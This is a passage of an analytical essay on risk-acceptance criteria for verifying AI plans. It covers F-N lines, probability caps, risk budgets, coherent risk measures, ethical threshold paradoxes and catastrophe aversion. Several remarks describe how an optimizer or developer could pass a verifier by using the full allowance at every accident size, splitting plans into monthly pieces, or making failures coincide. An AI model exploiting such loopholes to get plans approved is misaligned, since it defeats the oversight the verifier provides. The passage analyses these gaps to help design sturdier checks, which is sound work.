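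The criterion's main weakness is that it doesn't add up the risks from accidents of different sizes. Plan E therefore ties with C and D on the first line, although its expected deaths are 4.6 times as high. C uses the whole allowance for accidents with one death, D uses it for accidents with 10,000, and E uses it at five different levels. Eliminating every accident under E except the largest would make the plan identical to D and prevent an expected 0.36 deaths a year, but the intolerability would still be 1. Evans and Høj describe the test as a minimax rule, meaning that the result depends only on the worst point on a system's curve. The criterion can also give inconsistent verdicts when a regulator judges two systems separately and then together, as Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*.

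Høj's slides *F-N Criterion lines* give a more extreme example with the line F ≤ 0.01/N. A system whose accidents always kill N people, and that just meets the line, has N × 0.01/N = 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever N is. Another system, whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths, has 0.075 expected deaths a year. Two systems that are equally acceptable under the criterion can therefore differ in risk by a factor of 7.5.

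The factor comes from a harmonic sum. Expected deaths equal F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on, so if the largest possible accident kills 1,000 people, the total is

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.01 × 7.49 ≈ 0.075

The sum in brackets grows slowly as the maximum death toll of an accident rises. It is about 9.8 if accidents can kill up to 10,000 people, and about 23 if they can kill all eight billion people alive. With no maximum, it grows without limit, so a line with a slope of −1 and no cut-off would allow a system with infinite expected deaths. With a realistic maximum, the error is far smaller than the factor of 10,000 by which a probability cap can be off for the five plans.

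The HSE seems to have made the same calculation. The guidance for inspectors converts the British line into a limit of 75,000 on "potential loss of life" (expected deaths), which matches Høj's 0.075 a year if the unit is deaths per million years. It puts the lower edge of the ALARP band at 520, which fits a line a hundred times lower that stops at accidents with a hundred deaths. Inspectors were to prefer this measure to an index that gave large accidents extra weight, because researchers had recently questioned such weighting. For these sites, then, the HSE had largely replaced the line with a limit on expected deaths, set at the highest value the line could allow. That is lenient for a site that could have only one size of accident.

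### What the slope means

People usually defend a slope steeper than −1 as a way to express catastrophe aversion. *Use of risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a report from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes this aversion as preferring many small accidents that kill a total of 100 people to one accident that kills 100. The report found signs of this preference in accident statistics and surveys, but such evidence does not show whether the preference is justified.

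Høj reads the slope as an exponent on the number of deaths. On the line F = k/N^a, F × N^a is constant, so someone who regards all single-accident risks on the line as equally bad treats an accident with n deaths as n^a times as bad as an accident with one. A slope of −1 weights every death equally, while a slope of −2 gives each death in an accident that kills a hundred people a hundred times the weight of a death in an accident that kills one.

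Høj then converts this into money, valuing each death at seven million Swiss francs. The table shows how much harm, in millions of francs, each accident would have to cause beyond the deaths themselves.

| Deaths in the accident | Slope −1 | Slope −2 | Slope −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 630 | 6,930 |
| 100 | 0 | 69,300 | 6,999,300 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6,993,000 | 6,999,993,000 |

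An accident with 1,000 deaths would thus have indirect costs of nearly seven trillion francs with a slope of −2, and nearly 7,000 trillion with a slope of −3. Høj puts the world's yearly product at under 100 trillion. He recommends that analysts estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents, such as economic disruption, and include them explicitly.

The table is strong evidence against a slope of −3. It is weaker evidence against −2, since an accident that killed a thousand people could have political consequences that are hard to price, though seven trillion francs still seems far too much. The exponent also describes the criterion exactly only when each system has a single size of accident. For systems with many sizes, Høj's own objection applies more strongly to the steeper line. If one system on the line F = 0.01/N² has a single size of accident and another touches the line at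 every whole number up to 1,000, the second system's expected value of n² is about 13 times the first's. A regulator who wanted to count deaths this way would do better to calculate the average of n² directly.

*Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, another report from the same university, shows that the attitude behind a steep criterion line is also weaker than risk aversion as decision theorists define it. They call a person risk-averse if he or she prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. Someone might rate one, two and three deaths in a single accident as 1, 4 and 6.3 units of badness. The badness per death rises from 1 to 2 to 2.1, so this person would rather have three accidents with one death each than one accident with three deaths. But an even chance of one death or three has an average badness of 3.65, which is less than the 4 for two certain deaths.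 The same person would therefore choose the gamble, which a risk-averse person would refuse.

The report concludes that the boundary doesn't have to be straight. A curve steeper than −1 everywhere would express the same attitude. A regulator who only wants to favour many small accidents over one large accident therefore has no reason except convenience to choose a straight line or a slope of exactly −2.

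Momal interprets the slope as a weight on probability rather than on the number of deaths. Farmer's line with a slope of −1.5 keeps p × x^1.5 constant, where p is the probability of an accident and x its size. The same line also keeps p^0.67 × x constant, so we can't tell from the line alone which formula its designer had in mind. The choice of formula affects how much a safety improvement reduces the calculated risk. Halving the probability halves the risk under the first formula, but under the second an engineer has to divide the probability by nearly three to get the same reduction.

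To see whether specialists think this way, Momal collected 37 questionnaires from professionals at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, asking how far they would have to reduce the probability of an accident to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 or 10. Most answers were consistent with risk aversion, and the aversion was stronger for the larger of two accidents. But the survey is poor evidence for any particular slope, because the respondents found the questions extremely difficult and many seem to have applied a simple rule, such as repeating or squaring the number in the question.

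The Dutch slope of −2 can also come from a limit on variability. TU Delft describes a proposed national criterion that limits the expected number of deaths plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the yearly death toll varies around its average. For an accident that kills N people with a small probability p, the standard deviation is about N√p. Across 1,000 independent sites with the same risk it is √1,000 times as large. If the national limit is three deaths and the average is small enough to ignore, the condition is

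3 × √1,000 × N√p ≤ 3

which gives p ≤ 0.001/N², the Dutch line for industrial sites. The square-root spectral measure leads to a line with the same slope, since its score for such an accident is also N√p. A committee could therefore agree on a slope of −2 while its members disagreed about whether they were giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents, to rare outcomes or to variability.

### The line as a guide

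Regulators who use criterion lines can answer much of this criticism by saying that they don't base decisions on the line alone. The HSE describes its criteria as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense" and admits that F-N curves have drawbacks, but says they have proved helpful "in the absence of much else". In the Netherlands, according to TU Delft, an authority has to justify accepting a risk whether it is above or below the line. Hong Kong's guidelines serve partly to ensure that any decision to exceed them goes to a suitably senior official. British inspectors used a chemical site's position in the ALARP band to decide how detailed its risk assessment should be and how much the operator should spend on safety. At the time of the guidance, the HSE did not enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal.

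The reply works fairly well against Høj's example. If plan E were a British chemical site in the ALARP band, its operator would have to consider ways of preventing the smaller accidents. Preventing all of them would save an expected 0.36 deaths a year, worth about £594,000 a year at £1.65 million per death, before any disproportion factor. The later assessment therefore counts an improvement that the criterion line does not. When the line is used only to sort sites roughly before that assessment, a factor of 7.5 may matter less than the uncertainty in the estimated frequencies.

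But this defence depends on someone reviewing the plan after it passes. A verifier that automatically admitted every plan below the line would turn the line into a decision rule, and an optimizer searching for the most beneficial plan would have reason to use the full allowance at every N. Under F ≤ 0.1/N, with accidents of up to 10,000 deaths, such a plan could reach 0.98 expected deaths a year, more than twice as many as E, and still pass.

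## Adding up risks across many plans

A verifier will usually approve more than one plan, and the people exposed to those plans face their combined risk. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of plan A in separate warehouses, and the copies fail independently. Each has a 0.1% chance of causing one unit of harm, well within a 1% cap. The chance that none of them causes harm is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one violation is about 63%.

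A verifier that treated the 1,000 copies as a single plan would reject them by a wide margin, even though their total expected harm is 1, a tenth of that of plan B, which passes the same cap. If the verifier judges plans one at a time, the total chance of a violation can approach certainty. Judging them together limits that total, but the cap still doesn't account for severity.

### Dividing a total budget

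The simplest way to control the total is the union bound, a basic inequality of probability theory:

P(at least one violation) ≤ P(plan 1 violates) + P(plan 2 violates) + …

The sum on the right counts a scenario once for every plan that causes a violation in it, while the left side counts the scenario only once, so the sum is never less than the left side. The two sides are equal if no two plans cause a violation in the same scenario. The inequality holds whether or not the plans are independent, so a regulator can use it without knowing how they are related.

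A regulator can therefore set one limit for all plans and give each plan a share of it. A limit of 0.01 allows ten copies of plan A, whose probabilities add up to exactly that amount. If the copies are independent, the true probability of at least one violation is 0.00996, so the sum overstates it only slightly. If 1,000 plans share the limit equally, each gets 0.00001, which is enough for plan D but not for plan A.

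Dividing the risk budget equally among plans is rarely best. An AI that runs a hospital's power supply may be unable to get its probability of a violation below 0.005 at any reasonable cost, while one that schedules deliveries could reach 0.0001 by sending the vans out more slowly. Giving the hospital a larger share produces more benefit for the same total risk. Leaving room for plans that nobody has proposed yet is harder. A regulator could give the first plan half the budget, the next a quarter and so on, which never exceeds the total, but the tenth plan would get less than a thousandth of the budget. Renewing the budget every year is more practical, although a society that uses a full 1% every year has a 63% chance of at least one violation in a century, if the years are independent.

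The sum of the probabilities is also the expected number of plans that cause a violation, so a total budget still doesn't account for severity. The 1% budget allows ten copies of either plan A or plan B.

Without a total budget, a developer can evade a cap by dividing up the work. Plan C has a 10% chance of causing harm in a year, so it fails a 1% cap. If the risk is the same every month and the months are independent, the monthly chance is about 0.87%, and C passes if it is split into twelve monthly plans. A project with a 5% chance of a violation also passes if it is split into six independent stages of about 0.85% each. Developers may do this without meaning to evade the cap, since engineers often have good reasons to release a system in small steps.

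Limits on expected harm have the same loophole. A limit of one unit per plan rejects plan B, which has an expected harm of 10 units a year, but accepts B if it is split into monthly plans, each with an expected harm of about 0.83. However, a regulator can add the expected harms of the monthly plans to get exactly 10, whether or not the months are independent. Adding probabilities gives only an upper bound on the chance of at least one violation, and the bound becomes looser as the total grows. For the 1,000 copies of plan A, the bound is 1, while the true probability is 0.63. With either measure, a regulator has to decide in advance which plans to count together, such as all the plans that one developer runs in a year.

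### Coherent measures of risk

Banks face a similar problem when they set separate risk limits for many trading desks. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. The paper concerns financial positions, but the properties also apply to harm. Here ρ(L) is the score a measure gives to harm L, and c is a fixed number.

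| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every scenario, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A plan that never does more harm than another never scores worse |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | An extra harm that is certain adds exactly its own size |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(cL) = c × ρ(L), for c ≥ 0 | Doubling the harm in every scenario doubles the score |
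| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | Two plans together never score more than the sum of their scores |

Artzner and colleagues described subadditivity as "a merger does not create extra risk", a phrase Rau-Bredow quotes in a later critique of the idea. The property lets a bank's head office set a limit for each desk, knowing that the bank's overall risk score can't exceed the sum of the limits.

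Value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest level that harm stays at or below with at least a chosen probability. It is not subadditive, which means that the VaR of several plans together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. For example, two independent plans might each have a 0.006 chance of causing 100 units of harm and otherwise cause none. Each is harmless with probability 0.994, so each has a 99% VaR of zero. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.994², or about 0.012. This is more than 1%, so the pair has a 99% VaR of 100, although the separate VaRs add up to zero.

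Conditional value-at-risk (the average over the worst fraction of outcomes) behaves better. Each plan's harm falls entirely within its worst 1% of outcomes, so its 1% CVaR is 0.006 × 100 / 0.01 = 60. For the pair, there is a 0.000036 chance of 200 units of harm, and outcomes with 100 units fill the rest of the worst 1%:

(0.000036 × 200 + 0.009964 × 100) / 0.01 ≈ 100.4

This is below 120, the sum of the separate scores.

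A 1% probability cap is the same rule as requiring a 99% VaR of zero, so it also accepts each plan alone and rejects the pair. But the probability of a violation is subadditive, by the union bound. It isn't a coherent risk measure, because doubling every harm leaves it unchanged. A regulator can still fix the rule by capping each plan at ε and the pair at 2ε. The same fix doesn't work for VaR, because two limits of zero add up to zero.

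Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure can be calculated by taking a set of probability distributions, finding the expected harm under each and reporting the highest. For the 1% CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as it originally was. A verifier that scores each AI plan by its highest expected harm under any distribution in a credal set is therefore already using a coherent measure. The worst distribution may differ between plans, so adding the plans' scores can overstate their combined score but never understate it.

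Adding up the CVaRs of separate plans can greatly overstate their combined risk, whereas adding up their expected harms gives the correct total. A copy of plan A has a 1% CVaR of 0.1, so 1,000 copies have a combined budget of 100. If they fail independently, their true combined CVaR is only about 4.4, since the chance of five or more violations in a year is less than 0.4%. A regulator who divided up a CVaR budget by adding individual scores would reject many plans that would easily fit within the total.

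### Two systems on one criterion line

F-N criterion lines limit the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. Under these limits, a developer may gain by merging projects instead of splitting them. Evans and Verlander apply the line F ≤ 1/N to two systems. One has accidents that kill 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that kill 100 people with a frequency of 0.01 a year. Each system just reaches the limit at its own death toll, so each has an intolerability (the highest ratio of actual to permitted frequency) of 1.

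To judge the two systems together fairly, a regulator has to add their allowances, which gives F ≤ 2/N. In Evans and Høj's calculation, the combined frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.11, compared with an allowance of 0.2. The frequency of accidents with 100 deaths is 0.01, compared with an allowance of 0.02. The ratios are 0.55 and 0.5, and the pair's intolerability is the larger one, 0.55. Two systems that each use their full allowance therefore appear to use only 55% of their combined allowance.

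If both frequencies rise by half, each system scores 1.5 and fails, but the pair scores 0.825 and passes. The owner of two rejected chemical plants could in principle get them approved by registering them as one. Merging lowers the score because each system leaves part of its allowance unused at the death toll of the other's accidents, and the merger pools the unused parts. Two systems with accidents of the same size would gain nothing from merging.

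Evans and Verlander propose minimizing expected disutility instead. The analyst gives an accident with N deaths a disutility u(N), multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If u(N) is simply the number of deaths, each system scores 1 and the pair scores 2, which matches their combined limit. The pair's score is still the sum of the two systems' scores if u rises faster than N, so a regulator can give extra weight to large accidents without reintroducing the inconsistency.

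Their argument assumes that two just-tolerable systems are just tolerable together. This nearly requires scores to add up exactly, which already excludes most alternatives. CVaR fails the test too. If two plans each have a 0.006 chance of harm and just meet a limit of 60, together they score 100.4 against a combined limit of 120, a ratio of 0.84. Bankers regard this as a benefit of diversification, not an inconsistency, because a bank's capital has to cover its total losses and two independent losses seldom occur together.

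The condition is more convincing for public safety. A year without accidents at a plant in one town doesn't help people hurt by an explosion at a plant in another, so it should make no difference whether one company owns both plants. The banking view has some merit when victims of different accidents need the same limited resource, such as a region's burns unit, because two accidents in the same week could do more harm than the same accidents a year apart.

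Calculating expected disutility also requires deciding what counts as one accident. If u(N), the disutility of an accident that kills N people, is N², an explosion that kills 60 people in a factory and 40 in the school next door scores 10,000 as one accident and 5,200 as two. An operator could therefore lower its score by counting one accident as several. The total is unaffected by how accidents are divided only if disutility is proportional to the number of deaths.

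### The same problem in ethics

Philosophers have run into this problem with absolute moral rules, which forbid a kind of act however much good it would do. Nobody can be certain that an act will not break such a rule, so its defenders have to say how much risk it allows. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three answers. The first forbids any act that has some chance of breaking the rule, which makes almost every act wrong, since the person acting may have forgotten a promise that the act would break. The second forbids only acts that are certain to break the rule, so the rule almost never applies. The third is a probability cap, which forbids any act whose chance of breaking the rule is above a threshold t, whatever its benefits.

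Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Tarsney describes their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save either group is to shoot the skier above it. The rule allows killing someone who is deliberately endangering others but forbids killing an innocent person, and the skiers may not know what they are doing. If the threshold t is 10% and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent, shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17%, so shooting both is forbidden.

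Huemer thinks this violates a very plausible principle, that "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two actions is right whether or not you do the other, then it should be right to do both.

#### Rights and totals

One way to save the threshold is to apply it to a whole series of acts, as the total budget above does. Huemer objects that the series can be very long. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. If a million defendants have about that chance of innocence, the courts will punish about 50 innocent people, and the chance of punishing at least one is practically 100%. An absolute rule applied to the series would therefore abolish the criminal courts. Huemer adds that if the total covers everybody's acts, each conviction raises the standard of proof for the next trial. If it covers only one's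 own acts, a juror who has served before may need stronger evidence than a first-time juror on the same case.

These consequences are absurd for a rule meant to identify what is wrong in itself. They are less troubling for a regulator, who may use a budget as an administrative device, much as governments divide up a fishing quota. But early plans may use up the budget before somebody proposes a safer and more beneficial plan.

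Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith by applying the threshold to each potential victim instead. Their reasoning, as Lee-Stronach (2018) explains in *Morality Under Risk*, is that only individuals have rights, so the two skiers as a group have no right of their own. Neither skier faces more than a 9% chance of wrongful death, so on this view shooting both is permissible. The 1,000 copies of plan A are also acceptable if each endangers a different worker.

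The paradox returns when several acts endanger the same person. Lee-Stronach describes a patient who needs three treatments, each with a chance of harm below t, though the chance that at least one of them harms the patient is above t. Huemer's objection is more damaging. Suppose t is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy its million inhabitants. The shooting exceeds the limit but the bombing doesn't, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying, even though a million people are certain to die. A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit the total risk, which is a good reason for Hong Kong and other regulators to set both limits.

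#### Choosing among what remains

Patrick Hawley replies with a two-step rule, which Lee-Stronach also explains. An agent first eliminates every option whose chance of a violation is above t, then chooses the best of the rest, perhaps by maximizing expected utility. The first step eliminates shooting both skiers, so the agent shoots one. A verifier and a planner would divide the work similarly under a probability cap.

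Lee-Stronach objects that the first step may eliminate every option. Suppose a doctor has to treat thirty patients, each with a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance of responding well to drug B. The wrong drug harms a patient. The chance that all thirty are suited to drug A is only about 4%, so giving it to everyone is about 96% likely to harm somebody, which exceeds even a threshold of 95%. Giving everyone drug B is far worse. Giving some patients A and others B breaks a separate rule against using a drug that is more likely to do harm than the alternative. Giving everyone drug A is plainly the best choice, but the threshold excludes it. Dalrymple's specification avoids this problem because doing nothing always passes.

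Tarsney accepts a risk threshold for each choice but denies that the total risk of a series of choices has any further moral significance. Jackson and Smith had anticipated a view like this. In their example, a marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet, which looks like a single act with a 17% chance of killing an innocent person. Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices, one about each skier, and carries them out with one movement. But if the marksman can only hit both or neither, there is only one choice, and shooting is forbidden. Shooting both skiers with one bullet is therefore permissible only if the marksman could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive. A verifier following this view would approve 1,000 separable plans but reject the same plans if they could only be accepted or rejected together.

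#### Replacing the threshold

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate absolute priorities without a threshold. They discuss the view that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates their approach with numbers. One headache has a disutility of 1, two have 1.5, three have 1.75, and so on, but the total never reaches 2, which is the disutility of a death. No number of headaches outweighs a certain death, but a 1% chance of a death has an expected disutility of only 0.02, so a person may run that risk to prevent a headache.

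The scale is bounded, so it gives some people's headaches less weight than others', which is Smith's main complaint. The verdict also still depends on how choices are grouped. A 30% chance of a death has a disutility of 0.6, less than that of one headache, so the risk is worth accepting to prevent one. But ten such choices considered together risk an expected three deaths, with a disutility of 6 if deaths add up normally, to prevent ten headaches with a disutility of just under 2. Lee-Stronach acknowledges in the thesis that the approach needs a principled way to decide whether to evaluate single acts or sequences.

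A more general result suggests that applying the threshold to a different quantity won't help. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, considers theories that forbid an act when its own riskiness exceeds a fixed level, whatever the alternatives are. Riskiness can mean the probability of a violation, its expected amount, its variance or some similar quantity. Lee-Stronach proves that no such theory can at once give a verdict on every act, permit some risky acts, forbid others that might turn out harmless, and judge the same conduct the same way whether it is described as one act or many. Permitted risks eventually add up to a forbidden one, and this also happens with a fixed limit on each plan's expected harm, as the monthly version of plan B showed.

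The alternatives that satisfy Lee-Stronach's conditions compare options with one another. One is to minimize expected wrongdoing first and consider benefits only to break ties. This rule is consistent, but even a slight reduction in the chance of a violation outweighs any benefit, so a planner that can do nothing usually will. Barrington (2022) proposes a compromise that first removes acts with too low an expected "duty value" and then maximizes expected value among the rest. If the cut-off is a fixed level for each act, several acts that each pass it can still add up to more risk than it allows for one act.

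Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with a large but finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. The risk from two shots at the skiers then counts twice as much as the risk from one, and so do the lives saved, so the verdict on the pair follows from the verdicts on each shot. This is again a measure of expected harm, with weights that can reflect rights as well as injuries. Someone who believes that no benefit could ever justify a violation can't accept this solution, but would also have trouble defending a 1% cap.

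### When plans fail together

Both the union bound and the addition of expected harms assume that each plan's figures stay correct when the other plans are running. Huemer gives an example where this assumption fails. A technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. A verifier that examined each cut on its own would find no risk in either. Similarly, two AI systems that trade in the same market or draw on the same reservoir might be dangerous together even if each is safe on its own.

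Rau-Bredow raises a related objection to subadditivity, that a merger can create extra risk. The axiom covers only cases where the combined harm is the sum of the separate harms, L₁ + L₂, and an interaction adds harm that neither plan would cause alone. The objection therefore doesn't refute the mathematics, but a verifier has to model the plans together before relying on subadditivity.

Plans that don't affect one another can also fail together if they share a cause. The 1,000 copies of plan A might all run the same software, with a 0.001 chance that a defect makes every copy injure somebody in the same event. Each copy has the same risk as before. The table compares this case with independent failures, treating all the copies as one system. It uses the lines F ≤ 0.1/N and F ≤ 0.1/N² and counts each unit of harm as one death.

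| Measure for all 1,000 copies | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any violation | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| Sum of the separate chances | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 1 |
| 1% CVaR | 4.4 | 100 |
| Intolerability, slope −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Intolerability, slope −2 | 10 | 10,000 |

The shared defect turns scattered accidents into a possible disaster with 1,000 victims, yet it reduces the chance of any violation from 63% to 0.1%. A 1% cap on the whole system would reject the independent copies and admit the ones that fail together. Optimizing under that cap would therefore favor making failures coincide. A budget based on the union bound is cruder but safer here, because it adds up the separate chances and so rejects both versions. Of the measures in the table, only CVaR and the steeper F-N line rate the shared defect as worse.

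In most real systems, some failures have shared causes and others are independent. Reliability engineers often describe this mixture with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with others. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.001 chance of causing harm in a year, and a tenth of that risk comes from a shared defect, the chance that all of them cause harm in the same year is about one in 10,000. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 0.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

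Assuming independence can also make a single plan look safer than it is. Suppose a violation requires two safeguards to fail, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of a violation is one in a million. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both (a beta factor of 0.1), the chance is about one in 10,000. For example, adding a second copy of an alarm on the same power supply gives much less protection than multiplying the two failure probabilities would imply.

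Plans that pass the same verifier rely on the same world model. Suppose a regulator divides a 1% budget among 1,000 plans, and the verifier certifies each at 0.00001. If there is a 5% chance that the model omits a hazard that gives every plan a 1% chance of a violation, the total chance of a violation is about 6%, not 1%. The union bound still holds, but the certified probabilities in the sum are all too low.

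## Is one large disaster worse than many small harms?

Expected harm treats a thousand scattered accidents and one shared failure alike if the total harm is the same, while CVaR and steep F-N lines do not. Which treatment is right depends on whether it matters morally, apart from the total, that harms happen together.

Plans C and D both have an expected harm of 0.1. Suppose one unit of harm is one death and the same 10,000 people are equally exposed to either plan. C would kill one of them if it went wrong, while D is far less likely to go wrong but would kill them all if it did.

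Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define the terms precisely in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. One distribution of the number of deaths is more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other, which means it moves probability from the middle towards the extremes without changing the average. D is more catastrophic than C in this sense. A catastrophe-averse person prefers C, a catastrophe-accepting person prefers D, and a neutral person is indifferent.

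### Counting each death equally

People who are neutral between C and D usually believe that a death is equally bad for the person who dies however many others die that day, that the badness of many deaths is the sum of the badness of each, and that a chance of harm counts in proportion to its probability. Anyone who accepts all three claims has to measure plans by expected deaths.

The main argument for this linear view is that every alternative leads to more deaths. Suppose a regulator counts an accident with 100 deaths as heavily as 150 separate deaths, and has enough money to prevent either one such accident or 120 separate deaths. The regulator prevents the accident, and 20 more people die than if it had prevented the separate deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, reports that many writers find such preferences morally repugnant, because the preferences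 seem to place more value on a life when it is lost alongside others.

Cost-benefit analysis, which values safety by what people would pay for it, often leads to the same conclusion. If each of 1,000 people faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of death and cares only about surviving, each will pay the same to remove that risk whether it comes from a weak heart or from a chemical plant that would kill them all. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that this neutrality comes entirely from assuming that people care only about surviving. Most people also care how they die and what happens to their families, and an economist who measured those concerns might find that people would pay more to avoid one kind of risk than the other.

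Defenders of catastrophe aversion reject the second of the three claims, that badness adds up. They need to explain why the ten-thousandth death in a disaster adds more badness than a death on its own.

### What a disaster adds

Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One environmental problem will certainly kill 200 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Both have an expected toll of 200 deaths, but Sunstein would deal with the second problem first, because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

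One large disaster seems worse than the same number of deaths spread across many accidents. After an ordinary accident, ambulances come from the next town, courts settle the claims and other people take over the victims' jobs. A country that had lost two-thirds of its people would have few ambulances or courts left, and many survivors would die because they lacked things the dead used to provide. Some losses would also be permanent. A flood that kills all 500 speakers of a language destroys the language, which 500 separate deaths around the world would not do.

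Social disruption, a lost capacity to recover and irreversibility are good reasons to fear disasters, but they support a steeper weight on deaths only if they follow the number of deaths fairly closely. One can test this by keeping the number of deaths the same and changing the circumstances. The American president and vice-president do not fly together, because a single crash could then leave the country without either. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should fly together. If one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which, each member has the same chance of survival however they split up, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

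Both choices seem sensible, but no weighting of the number of deaths can justify both. A rule that makes two deaths together more than twice as bad as one would require splitting up the family as well as the politicians. The two cases differ in the damage to the people left behind, which analysts can count directly, as Høj recommends.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reach a similar conclusion from several empirical studies. They examine the common proposal to make the social cost of an accident proportional to N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α is greater than 1, and argue that no function of N is adequate. One reason is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble, so an accident that does little direct harm can have enormous consequences if it makes later accidents seem more likely or more serious. For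 example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, so N^α is zero for any such α, but it changed American nuclear regulation and public opinion for decades.

Counting further harms directly makes D worse than C, though perhaps not by much. If killing 10,000 people at once would cause another 2,000 deaths in the surrounding region, D's expected toll rises from 0.1 to 0.12. For D to be ten times as bad as C, the further harms would have to be nine times as great as the disaster's immediate harm. That is hard to believe if the victims are a town in a functioning country, but easier if they include most of the country's doctors. Squaring the number of deaths instead makes D 10,000 times as bad as C, whoever the victims are.

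A steeper weight can still stand in for the aftermath when nobody can estimate it, but the analyst should then leave the aftermath out of L to avoid counting the same damage twice. This substitute is least useful for human extinction, where the irreversible loss is mostly the loss of later generations. An analyst who thinks it would be bad if those generations never existed can add that loss to the harm directly. Extinction then comes out vastly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, even with each life counted equally. An analyst who doesn't hold that view has much less reason to treat the last deaths differently from the others.

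### Equal risks and shared fates

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness, even when only two people are at risk. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin, 1983) compares four ways of exposing two people to an expected total of one death.

| Arrangement | Each person's risk | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one death | Chance of two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person dies | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
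| One coin decides which of them dies | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each person tosses a separate coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One coin decides whether both die | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a preference for balancing individual risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes, if one scores outcomes only by the number of deaths. Let u(n) be the value of an outcome with n deaths. Someone who thinks separate coins fairer than sacrificing a named person must hold that

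0.25 u(0) + 0.5 u(1) + 0.25 u(2) > u(1)

Subtracting 0.5 u(1) from both sides and doubling what remains gives

0.5 u(0) + 0.5 u(2) > u(1)

The left side is now the value of a coin flip in which either both people die or neither does, and the right side is the value of exactly one death. So a person who wants to share the risk equally has to prefer the coin flip, which is the catastrophe-accepting choice.

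The algebra is correct, but the philosopher John Broome found a weakness in how Keeney represents fairness. The first two rows of the table have the same numbers of deaths, so Keeney's formula scores them equally, although most people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick the victim. The coin toss also gives both people the same risk with no chance of a double death, so it achieves both of the aims that are supposed to conflict.

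Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, explain how this is possible. Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent, but when a coin toss decides which one of two people dies, their risks are perfectly dependent. In one of the paper's examples, two people have independent chances of death of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. A policy that equalizes their risks at 3/8 each can leave that chance at 1/8, reduce it to zero or raise it to 3/8, depending on how the new risks are correlated. Keeney's conflict is therefore real for hazards like separate car journeys, but it need not arise for a dam or shared software, where the correlation matters at least as much as the individual risks.

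Linnerooth-Buyer objects to a different premise, that only outcomes matter. A person might prefer separate coins to a common coin because people like to determine their own fate. Drivers feel that they do, while neighbours of a chemical plant don't. A person with this preference can favour separate coins over both the named sacrifice and the common coin without contradiction, though the combination is irrational under expected utility theory. This concern doesn't help much with C and D if one AI system generates the risk in both, because nobody exposed to the risk controls the odds under either plan.

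Equal treatment before the event doesn't distinguish C from D either, since everyone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of death under both. The plans differ in how equal people are afterwards. If C goes wrong, one person dies and 9,999 live. Under D, either everyone lives or everyone dies.

#### The case for one fate

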